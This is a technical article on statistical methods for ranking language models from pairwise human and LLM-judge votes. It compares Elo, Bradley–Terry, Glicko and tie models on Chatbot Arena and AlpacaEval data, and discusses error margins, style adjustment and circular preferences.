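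Another remedy is to let the ratings update for a while, then average them over time. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that these averages approach the true strengths at a rate competitive with the best methods that process all the results together, if K is small enough for the number of games. Their proof uses a version of Elo that caps extreme ratings. The organiser can keep a running average for each model instead of storing every verdict.

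### The first systematic test on language models

LMSYS first chose Elo for Arena because it wanted to update ratings as votes came in. According to Arena's launch announcement, its earlier method, which used GPT-4 as the judge, offered no scalable way to do this. LMSYS soon noticed that the Elo ratings varied considerably. It tried to find a K that kept ratings stable but still let new models climb quickly, and eventually averaged the results of 1,000 random reorderings of the votes.

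*Elo Uncovered* was the first systematic study of how the choice of K and the order of verdicts affect ratings of language models. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 verdicts between two models as flips of a weighted coin, with the better model winning 51%, 55% or 60% of the time. Both models started at 1400, and K ranged from 1 to 64. The researchers compared the ratings from a single order with the average over 100 reshufflings of the same verdicts.

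The ratings were highly stable when the better model won 60% of the time. When its win probability was close to 50%, ratings computed from a single ordering of the comparisons often ranked the worse model higher, and a larger K made this more common. Averaging over reshuffled orderings made the ratings more stable, but using more than 100 reshufflings added little.

The variance formula roughly estimates how often a single order should fail. The last column of this table shows how often the worse model would win most of the 1,000 verdicts by luck.

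| Better model's win probability | True gap | Wrong leader at K = 32 | Wrong leader at K = 4 | Worse model wins most verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 points | 46% | 40% | 25% |
| 55% | 35 points | 32% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 70 points | 17% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

By this estimate, even with a 60% win probability, about one order in six would end with the wrong model ahead at K = 32. At 55%, the verdicts taken together almost always identify the better model, but online Elo loses much of that information, which reshuffling recovers.

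When the better model's true win rate is only 51%, the main problem is sampling error in the verdicts. If the worse model happens to win 505 of the 1,000 comparisons, reshuffling them doesn't change that count, so averaging over many orders makes the ratings steadier but still puts the wrong model ahead. For an evenly matched pair at K = 32, averaging over 100 reshufflings would cut the error due to order from about 75 points to about 7, but the sampling error from 1,000 verdicts would stay at about 11 points unless new verdicts were collected.

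Boubdir and colleagues report standard errors across reshufflings. These shrink as the number of reshufflings grows, so they don't measure uncertainty about which model people prefer. LMSYS took Arena's error margins from the spread of the 1,000 reordered ratings, which made them too wide because the spread included the fluctuations of online Elo.

### Three models and a K that is too small

Boubdir and colleagues also simulated three models, comparing A with B and B with C, but never A with C. In one of four set-ups, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, so the correct order was A, B, C. At K = 1, B's rating averaged 1343 over 100 reshufflings and C's averaged 1361, so C was wrongly ranked above B.

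Slow updating caused the mistake. B lost points directly to A from the start, while C never played A and could lose points only to B. C should have fallen almost as far as B, but at K = 1 it hadn't fallen far enough by the end of the simulation. Slow updating caused the reverse problem in another set-up, where B rose by beating C and pulled ahead of the slightly better A. At K = 16, the average ranking was correct in all four set-ups, although a single order still gave the wrong ranking in two.

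This happened because the ratings hadn't converged. The researchers present it as evidence that Elo doesn't always respect transitivity, the principle that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. But ratings are numbers, so the order they give can't be circular, and the simulated preferences weren't circular either.

The study includes a smaller test using human votes on 400 prompts, excluding ties. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL in 64% of comparisons and stayed ahead regardless of K and the order of comparisons. Dolly-v2-7B beat Dolly-v2-12B in only 51%. The two Dolly models' ratings were volatile with a single order but stable with 100 reshufflings and a fairly small K. The researchers recommend at least 100 reshufflings, with a small K for close models and a larger one when one model is clearly better.

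Reshuffling removes much of online Elo's convenience, because the organiser has to store every verdict. It is then more direct to fit all the verdicts together, as Arena now does. *GeoArena* (2025), which tests geographic reasoning from images, and *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, both use Bradley–Terry ratings because online Elo depends too much on the order of verdicts when models don't change. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) still calculates sequential Elo ratings but adds a Bradley–Terry fit for the same reason.

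### How well online Elo predicts the next result

Online Elo needs only the current ratings and the latest verdict. Each update changes two ratings and takes the same time no matter how many verdicts came before. This suits a service that has to update its ratings immediately or can't keep its users' votes. Forecasting is also easy, since the ratings before each comparison can be used to predict its result.

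The best evidence that Elo predicts well comes from *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025), which tested rating systems on records from eight competitions, including chess, tennis, the computer game StarCraft and Arena. Each system predicted every result from the earlier ones and was scored by its average loss. For any result other than a draw, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to that result. A lower loss is better, and always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693.

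Researchers have compared Elo with several alternatives. The most flexible, called Pairwise, keeps a separate win rate for each pair of contestants and makes no assumption about how the pairs relate. Another, Elo2k, gives each contestant several numbers instead of one, so it can represent circular preferences.

| Data | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
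| StarCraft | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone (a card game) | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Elo did well even though the researchers' tests rejected the Bradley–Terry model for all eight datasets. The researchers explain this by splitting a system's loss into two parts. The first is the loss from the best fixed ratings that could be chosen with all the results known in advance. The second, called regret, is the extra loss from having to learn the ratings along the way. A flexible system can reduce the first part, but it has more to learn, which can increase its regret.

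A tennis dataset contains 190,230 matches between 7,245 players, who form about 26 million possible pairs. Most pairs never met, so a separate win rate for each pair would be little better than a guess. Elo can predict the result of two players' first match from their results against other opponents.

For Elo, a general theorem about gradient methods limits the average regret to a multiple of √(N/T), where N is the number of contestants and T is the number of results. This bound holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong or the contestants change, but it is loose. With the researchers' constants, it allows a regret of about 0.2 on Arena, far more than the differences in the table.

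Arena's data contain 1.49 million comparisons of 129 models, an average of about 180 for each possible pair, so they aren't sparse. Elo2k had enough data to learn its extra numbers, but even with hindsight those numbers would hardly have improved its predictions. Elo's advantage over Pairwise was only 0.0012, and the researchers had tuned Elo's settings while giving Pairwise a fixed rule. The Arena result is better read as a near-tie, with one number per model predicting about as well as a separate win rate for each of the 8,256 pairs.

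The result is also weak evidence about Elo with a constant K, because Tang, Wang and Jin used a step that shrank as results accumulated. For closely matched contestants, the formulas of Zanco and colleagues imply that the fluctuations from a constant K add about K/(8s) to the average loss. At K = 4 this is 0.003, more than twice Elo's advantage over Pairwise. At K = 32 it is 0.023, which would cancel about 70% of Elo's improvement over always predicting 50%.

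Elo did less well in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often each rating system correctly predicted a win, a loss or a draw on three sets of Arena votes, covering text, search and images. Elo's accuracy was a median of 3.6 percentage points below that of three other online systems. On the image votes, it predicted 42.8% of results correctly, compared with 47.0% for an online version of Bradley–Terry. That version uses almost the same update as Elo, except that it counts a draw as both a win and a loss, so the difference probably comes largely from the step size rather than from a better theory of how models compare.

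Draws made up 30% to 40% of the votes, and the update rule handles them poorly. If a model with a 100-point lead draws, it scores 0.5 against an expected 0.64, so it loses 4.5 points at K = 32. The rule treats a draw as evidence that the models are closer in strength than their ratings indicate. But in 106,000 text comparisons, draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. They were 37% more likely on the prompts that GPT-4.1 rated as easiest, where both models can give a good answer.

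When the researchers skipped the updates after draws, Elo's accuracy rose by a relative 3.0%, even though its predictions were still scored on draws. The other three systems gained 0.5% to 1.1%. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help, so the improvement came from ignoring draws.

### When the contestants change

The strongest reason to give old verdicts less weight is that a contestant's strength may have changed. At K = 32, a verdict loses half its influence on a model's rating after about 15 more comparisons involving that model, and at K = 4 after about 120. A language model with fixed weights does not change in strength, so giving its old verdicts less weight only discards good evidence.

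Hosted models are a partial exception, because the company that runs a model can replace it without changing its name. On 27 June 2023, OpenAI switched its GPT-4 service from the March version to the June version. Arena counted votes for both as votes for one model until LMSYS separated them that December. The March version then had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, which gives the older version a 57% probability of beating the newer one.

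Online Elo could have followed a drop of that size, but a faster response would have made the rating noisier. At K = 32, the rating would have moved halfway to its new value in about 15 comparisons, but its fluctuations would have had a standard deviation of 53 points, which is larger than the drop. At K = 4, the standard deviation would have been only 19 points, but moving halfway would have taken about 120 comparisons. That is still fast for a site where popular models receive thousands of votes.

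The dates alone don't establish what caused the gap. LMSYS noted that Arena's users might have changed over the summer, and that the March version had never been compared with the models added after July. It put the March version back on the site to compare the two directly, and after 1,000 new votes the older version was still performing well. A model's measured strength can therefore change without any change to its weights, if different people start voting or voters ask for different things.

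When a provider announces an update, the organiser can treat each version as a separate contestant, as LMSYS decided to do. Online Elo gives older results less weight, which is most useful when a provider changes a model without announcing it, or when a system's answers depend on something that keeps changing, such as live web search.

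## Bradley–Terry ratings: fitting all comparisons at once

A Bradley–Terry fit finds the strengths with the highest likelihood, given all the verdicts together. If model i beat model j wᵢⱼ times, and the strengths imply a win probability of pᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−(λᵢ − λⱼ))), the quantity to maximise is

log-likelihood = Σ wᵢⱼ × ln pᵢⱼ

At the peak every slope is zero, which means that the fitted strengths reproduce each model's total number of wins.

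Suppose three models have played 420 comparisons without ties. Each row shows how often a model beat the others.

| | Beat A | Beat B | Beat C | Total wins | Comparisons | Win rate | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 15 | 75 | 120 | 62.5% | 1093 |
| B | 40 | – | 210 | 250 | 400 | 62.5% | 1026 |
| C | 5 | 90 | – | 95 | 320 | 29.7% | 880 |

A program can start by giving all three the same strength. A's expected wins are then 60, B's 200 and C's 160. A and B won more than that and C won fewer, so the program raises A's and B's strengths, lowers C's and recalculates the expected wins, repeating until they match the actual wins. The log-likelihood has only one peak, so the starting point doesn't matter.

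The fit gives λ_A − λ_B = 0.386 and λ_B − λ_C = 0.840. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts these gaps to 67 and 146 points on the Elo scale. A and B have the same win rate, but A is rated well above B because most of B's comparisons were against the weak model C.

The fitted strengths reproduce each model's total wins exactly, but only approximate its wins against each opponent. They imply that A should beat B 59.5 times and C 15.5 times, but the actual counts were 60 and 15. A fit with one strength per model has only two independent differences in strength, which generally aren't enough to match the table's three separate win rates exactly.

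### Links between the models

Only the differences between ratings matter, so the program needs a rule to set their overall level. The ratings in the example average 1000. LMSYS's research paper on Arena fixes one model's strength at zero, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) makes the strengths average zero.

The fit can rank two models that were never compared directly. Without the 20 comparisons between A and C, it would put A 70 points above B and B 147 points above C, which predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. But if no chain of comparisons connected two groups of models, adding 500 points to every rating in one group wouldn't change the likelihood, so the ratings wouldn't show which group was better.

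Connecting all the models through comparisons doesn't guarantee finite ratings. If a model has won every comparison, a higher rating always makes its record more probable, so its fitted strength is infinite. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for finite ratings, which dates from 1957. However the models are divided into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten one in the other group. Even then, a nearly perfect record gives an unstable rating. One loss in 50 comparisons against the same opponent implies a lead of 676 points, and two losses imply 552.

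The usual remedy is to add a small penalty on extreme strengths, which keeps every rating finite. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a document-parsing benchmark, uses such a penalty to stabilise its fit.

### Arena's change of method

The likelihood is the product of one probability per verdict, so the order of the verdicts doesn't affect the fit. In the earlier example where A won two comparisons and B won one, online Elo put A ahead by 23 or 35 points depending on the order. A Bradley–Terry fit always puts A ahead by 120 points, which corresponds to odds of 2 to 1.

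LMSYS announced Arena's move from online Elo to this fit on 7 December 2023, when the site had more than 130,000 votes on over 45 models. Because the fit assumes that each model's strength is fixed, LMSYS also began to rate dated versions of commercial models separately. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 differed by six points, while those of GPT-4 differed by 49.

The change also improved the error margins. According to Arena, the new margins reflected the amount of evidence for each model, so recently added models with few votes had visibly wider margins.

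### Arena's procedure in 2026

A public model now needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy. Before the fit, Arena removes some of the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes the main filters:

- For the most frequently repeated prompts, Arena keeps only a limited number of votes. When it strengthened this filter in July 2025, it removed about 10% of all votes.
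- A language model flags conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity. These accounted for less than 4% of votes.
- Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

Arena then weights each vote by the inverse of how often that pair of models appears. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, this would not change the ratings on average, because any mix of opponents would lead to the same strengths. When the model is only roughly right, the ratings depend on the mix. In the three-model example, the weights make the 20 votes between A and C count as much as the 300 between B and C. A's lead over B falls from 67 points to 63, and its lead over C falls from 213 to 201.

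According to Arena's policy, weighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. It also makes them less precise, because a few votes on a rare pair carry a lot of weight.

The fit can also correct for known biases. A Bradley–Terry fit is a form of logistic regression in which each vote is a row of data, with +1 in one model's column, −1 in the other's and 0 elsewhere. An organiser can add a column for anything else that might sway the voter, and the fit estimates its effect along with the models' strengths.

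In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it had been turning into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models made by the same organisation as the model the visitor had been chatting with. To account for these biases, Arena added a column for each one to the Bradley–Terry fit for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

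### Adjusting for length and style

The best-known extra columns describe how an answer looks. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four of them, for the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For length, the column contains

z = (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B)

The relative length difference, z, is about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The log-odds that A wins become λ_A − λ_B + γz, where γ is the estimated effect of length. If γ were 0.25, an answer twice as long as the other would gain a 14-point advantage. The adjusted strengths estimate how two models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

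Length had a much larger effect than the other three features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first.

Good models might also write longer answers, which would make length look more persuasive than it is. Giving each model its own strength deals with much of this problem. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which fits the same kind of statistical model to votes from the French site Compar:IA, notes that the style effects are then estimated after accounting for stable differences between language models.

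That doesn't help when a single model's longer answers are also its better ones. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang note that an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and more accurate. The adjustment would wrongly treat some of that accuracy as style. Style effects also vary by task. In August 2025, LMArena made unadjusted ratings the default on its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

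### Two ways to calculate an error margin

A bootstrap estimates random error by reusing the data. In the three-model example, a program would draw 420 votes at random from the 420 recorded, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It would then fit the strengths again, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of each model's resulting ratings form its confidence interval.

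The alternative is a formula that needs only one fit. Ordinary standard errors come from H, the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, because a sharp peak leaves little doubt about where the top is. But this assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Robust standard errors also use M, which measures how widely the slopes for individual votes actually vary:

variance = H⁻¹ M H⁻¹

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because M sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is correct and the votes have equal weights, H and M match and the formula reduces to H⁻¹. If the model is wrong, the formula still gives valid margins for the strengths that best describe the votes.

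In the example, A's 67-point lead over B has a margin of about 65 points, so the 95% interval runs from 2 to 132 and just excludes zero. With Arena's weights, the lead is 63 points with a margin of 73, so the interval includes zero. The margin grows because a vote with 15 times the weight contributes 15 times as much to H but 225 times as much to M.

LMSYS preferred the sandwich formula in its 2024 paper because it gave narrower intervals in simulations with many votes. The leaderboard used a bootstrap until July 2025, when LMArena introduced weights and switched to a sandwich formula that accounts for them. The two methods gave nearly the same intervals, but the weights made the intervals wider and so produced more ties in the ranking.

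### From intervals to ranks

Arena used to rank a model as 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so models could share a rank. It now numbers the models without ties and adds a "rank spread". The best rank in the spread follows the old rule. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of the model's own interval.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the site's public ranking software, includes ratings for ten leading models, fitted to votes released in July 2025. The table shows six of these models, with rank spreads calculated across all ten.

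| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Old shared rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March preview) | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 2 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 2 | 2–9 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May version) | 1074 | 1067–1082 | 3 | 3–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061 | 1055–1067 | 6 | 6–10 |

Under the old rule, five models would have shared second place, although their ratings ranged from 1075 to 1098. The rank spread shows that their positions were uncertain without presenting them as equal.

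Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for the March preview and o3 overlap, but their ratings are 18.5 points apart. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, this gap has a margin of error of 17.2 points, so it is probably real. The margin for the gap is smaller than the sum of the two ratings' margins because both ratings are unlikely to be off by their full margins in opposite directions.

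Checking every gap separately has the opposite problem of finding differences that don't exist. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, separate 95% intervals would wrongly show a difference in about two pairs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) therefore widens the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain the true gaps at once. One model counts as better than another only if the whole interval for their gap is above zero, and each model's range of ranks depends on how many models count as better or worse than it.

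With few comparisons, these ranges can be very wide. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament between 11 coding agents, the leader's 95% range ran from first to fifth place, and no two neighbours in the ranking were statistically distinguishable.

### What the intervals leave out

These intervals show only how much the estimated strengths would vary if the organiser collected new votes in the same way. They don't account for judge bias. If every judge favours longer answers and the fit doesn't control for length, more votes narrow the interval around the wrong strength.

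The intervals also treat each vote as independent. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast Arena's 243,000 votes, and ten votes reflecting one person's taste add less information than votes from ten different people. An organiser can account for this by resampling voters in the bootstrap, keeping each person's votes together. *AmbiHTMLBench* does this with documents, resampling 1,113 blocks of pages along with every comparison made on them. Outsiders can't resample voters in the Arena data used by *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), because the data don't identify who cast each vote.

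*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024, the results varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes should. If repeated voting and similar links between votes caused all the excess, the error margins should have been about 30% wider. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the figure was 1.13, which would widen the margins by about 6%. Some of the excess may instead come from pairs that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

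The choice of prompts adds further uncertainty, because an interval applies only to the mix of prompts that produced it. A change in that mix can move a rating even if the model and people's tastes stay the same. The chats that Arena converted into comparisons in 2026 contained longer and harder prompts and more coding, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the votes.

Even when each rating has a narrow interval, the win probability implied for a particular pair can be wrong. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two versions of the same model were more one-sided than the ratings implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this effect changed ratings by only 2.2 points on average and left the order almost unchanged. Arena's ranking is therefore reliable in this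 respect, but a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should compare the two directly.

### Three ways to count a tie

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. In 2023, Arena counted a tie as half a win for each language model. Other statistical models add a parameter ν for how readily judges declare a tie.

In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge declares a tie when the difference between two answers seems smaller than a threshold. The probability that i wins is πᵢ/(πᵢ + νπⱼ), where a higher ν means a higher threshold. In the Davidson model, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are proportional to πᵢ, πⱼ and ν√(πᵢπⱼ).

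Suppose A beats B 50 times, loses 20 times and ties 30 times.

| Treatment of ties | A's lead on the Elo scale |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 108 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 120 points |
| Davidson | 159 points |
| Ties left out | 159 points |

With a single pair, the Davidson model gives the same lead as leaving out the ties, because the odds of a win against a loss don't involve ν. The size of a lead can still depend on how a leaderboard treats ties, so a 100-point gap on one leaderboard may not equal a 100-point gap on another. The order usually changes less. *ORAV* (2026), which ranks systems that generate video with sound, got the same order with all three treatments of ties.

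Ameli and colleagues tested the tie models on Arena's votes and found that a single ν for all pairs gave errors of more than 10% for ties. They then gave each pair its own ν, the sum of a contribution from each of the two language models, because some language models tie more often than others. This reduced the errors for ties by a factor of about 100 and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount.

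A close fit to votes already collected doesn't guarantee better predictions. Bakshi and colleagues describe Ameli and colleagues' results on held-out votes as mixed. In their own tests, a Bradley–Terry fit with a tie tendency for each model had an average loss of about 1.05, compared with 1.10 for giving a win, a loss and a tie equal chances. Adding terms for related models to this fit lowered the loss by only 0.00096, and 0.00091 of that came from predicting ties better. Ameli and colleagues' other proposal, which lets the results of different models be correlated, lowered the loss by at most 0.0002 and did worse on pairs of models that were not in the data used to fit it.

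### What a draw is evidence of

Tang and colleagues, whose work on draws is described in the section on Elo, raise a more basic objection. They argue that a draw often reflects the prompt rather than the models being equally strong. Draws were more common on easy prompts, and 35% more likely on the prompts that GPT-4.1 rated as most objective, where two models can easily give the same correct answer.

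Ignoring draws raised the accuracy of an online version of Bradley–Terry by a relative 1.1% and that of Elo by 3.0%. Both systems update their ratings after each vote, so the gain might be different for a model fitted to all the votes at once.

The evidence is strongest against counting a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls their ratings together after every draw. It is weaker against the tie models. In Tang and colleagues' data, draws were only slightly rarer in the tenth of comparisons with the widest rating gaps. The Davidson model predicts a similarly small decline. If equally rated models tie 35% of the time, it predicts ties 34% of the time at a 100-point gap and 32% at a 200-point gap. The Rao–Kupper model predicts a steeper fall, to 33% and 26%. But neither includes the prompt, which seems to predict draws better than the rating gap does.

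### Elo, Bradley–Terry and Glicko on large and small datasets

Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is and moving uncertain ratings further after each result. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared Glicko with Elo, Bradley–Terry and a method based on random walks between models, using a large, uneven set of Arena votes and a small, balanced set called SLAM.

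The researchers fitted each method to three quarters of the comparisons and used it to predict how many of the rest each model would win. They scored these predictions with F1, where 1 means perfect agreement. They also counted how often the final ranking kept the order of three models when the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third.

| | Arena | SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 57 | 11 |
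| Comparisons | 244,978 | 2,858 |
| Comparisons per model | 954–30,416 | 501–529 |
| F1: Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| F1: Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| F1: Bradley–Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Order kept: Elo | 68% | 53% |
| Order kept: Glicko | 57% | 53% |
| Order kept: Bradley–Terry | 77% | 57% |

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Bradley–Terry for small or balanced datasets and Glicko for large, uneven ones, because Glicko rates models with few comparisons conservatively. They advise against Elo, despite its high F1 score on Arena, because its results depend heavily on K.

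The methods differ little in the SLAM results. The percentages are consistent with a total of 120 groups of three, so Bradley–Terry kept the order in only about four more groups than Glicko. When every model has nearly the same number of comparisons against the same opponents, all these methods give nearly the same ranking as a simple win rate.

The low F1 score for Bradley–Terry on Arena is harder to explain. The researchers blame lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo's 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, and conclude that the fit overestimates such models. Yet a maximum-likelihood fit reproduces each model's total wins in the data it was fitted to, so the totals it predicts for similar new data should also be close. The cause may be how the study split the data or handled ties. In contrast, Tang and colleagues found that an online version of Bradley–Terry was more accurate than Elo and about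 as accurate as Glicko-2, a later version of Glicko.

Averaging Elo ratings over 10,000 reshufflings, with K at 25, gave different rankings on SLAM when done twice, but this is limited evidence against Elo. By the variance formula for online Elo, such an average should fluctuate by less than a point, so only models with almost identical ratings should have changed places. A Bradley–Terry fit would give the same order every time, but its error margins would be too wide to separate those models.

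## Circular preferences and the choice of opponents

Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings give each model a single strength and set the log-odds of a win equal to the difference in strength. This assumes that the models can be put in order, and also that odds multiply along a chain. If A has 2 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has 3 to 1 odds of beating C, then A must have 6 to 1 odds of beating C, even if nobody has compared A and C.

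Real verdicts can break this rule. As Fang and colleagues point out, n models have n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities but only n − 1 independent differences in strength. The clearest failure is a set of intransitive verdicts, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because no three strengths can reproduce that pattern.

A program that fits Elo ratings will still return them when preferences are circular. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons. The ratings then depend on how often the organiser compared each pair.

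| A–B comparisons | B–C comparisons | C–A comparisons | A's rating | B's rating | C's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1053 | 1000 | 947 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 947 | 1053 | 1000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1000 | 947 | 1053 |

Any of the three can come first, even though the win probabilities are unchanged. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains that a maximum-likelihood fit moves towards the closest consistent approximation of the verdicts. The pairs with the most comparisons have the most influence on which approximation is closest. In the second row, the fit gives A a 65% chance of beating C, although A actually loses to C 60% of the time.

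### A wrong order without a cycle

The schedule of games can also make ratings misleading when the true order is consistent. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang and colleagues give an example with five players, numbered from best to worst. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. But player 2 plays only players 1 and 4, and player 3 plays only player 5.

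Player 3 wins 99% of its games against player 5, which puts it about 800 points ahead. Player 2 wins 70% against player 4, a lead of about 150 points, and player 4 is almost level with player 5. The fit therefore rates player 3 about 640 points above player 2. Player 2 would also have beaten player 5 in 99% of games, but they never played each other. When the researchers simulated 10,000 games and resampled them, the two players' ranges of ratings were far apart, so error margins wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

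Comparing every pair equally often removes this problem. Tang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the fit then ranks players by their average win rate, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Arena's weights for rarely compared pairs have a similar purpose and would return all three models in the table to 1000.

The ratings still depend on which models take part. If the organiser adds an exact copy of B to the circular example and compares every pair equally often, A's average win rate rises to 53%, both copies of B have 50%, and C falls to 47%. A now ranks first because the pool contains two models that it beats.

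### Contradictory judges and specialised models

Intransitive verdicts have two main causes. The first is a judge that contradicts itself, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A on a single prompt. The second is that models are good at different kinds of prompt. Suppose a judge ranks three models' answers like this:

| Prompts | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
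| Writing | B | C | A |
| Mathematics | C | A | B |

If the benchmark has equally many prompts of each kind, A beats B on two thirds of them, B beats C on two thirds and C beats A on two thirds, even though the judge's preferences are consistent on every prompt. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, says systematic cycles can arise this way when items have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons. Three groups of voters with different tastes could produce the same result.

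The two causes need different remedies. A better judge, or one that sees each pair in both orders, should give fewer contradictory verdicts. But the cycle in the table would remain even with a perfect judge or a million more verdicts. For cycles like this, the organiser can publish a separate ranking for each kind of prompt.

The distinction can be less clear when a language model is the judge. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles in a model's choices may come from several internally consistent orderings, though researchers usually treat them as noise around a single ordering. For example, a judge might prioritize accuracy when comparing A with B, but tone when comparing B with C.

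Cycles can also arise by chance. If three answers are equally good and the judge picks the winner of each pair at random, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular, so a cycle appears 25% of the time.

### Circular verdicts on AlpacaEval

In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of one baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges' verdicts on these instructions were consistent enough to justify using a single baseline.

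They asked the judge to compare each pair of answers four times, twice in each order, and averaged its probability of preferring each answer. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They looked for contradictions among three models' answers to the same instruction, including both full cycles and milder cases, such as A beating B and B beating C while A only tied with C. The table gives the share of instructions with a contradiction, first under this rule for ties and then with any preference, however slight, counted as a win.

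| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, slight preferences count | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, slight preferences count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Weaker two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Stronger two close | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences contradicted each other most when the three models being compared were close. Most of the contradictions involved a near-tie, and full cycles were rare. GPT-3.5-Turbo's figures were high because, on more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences reversed when the answers were swapped, so its averages were often near 50%.

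Position bias also caused most of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions. When it judged the three close models, all its preferences stayed the same after a change of order on 217 instructions, and only one of those instructions had a contradiction. There were 67 contradictions among the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause and that a judge's criteria can themselves be circular, but one case in 217 is weak evidence for this.

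Asking the judge to reason first made its preferences less dependent on order but raised the number of contradictions from 68 to 153. This may be because reasoning makes a judge's probabilities more extreme. If the judge then reverses its verdict when the order changes, the average across the two orders is almost exactly 50%, which counts as a tie. A checklist of criteria made little difference, reducing contradictions from 68 to 64.

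The tests used old models as judges, but Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o-mini and on a sample of prompts from another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

### From single prompts to whole models

Averaging over prompts removed most of the contradictions found on single prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another, which gives 1,140 groups of three, and found no cycle in the overall win rates. When they kept only one randomly chosen judgement per comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

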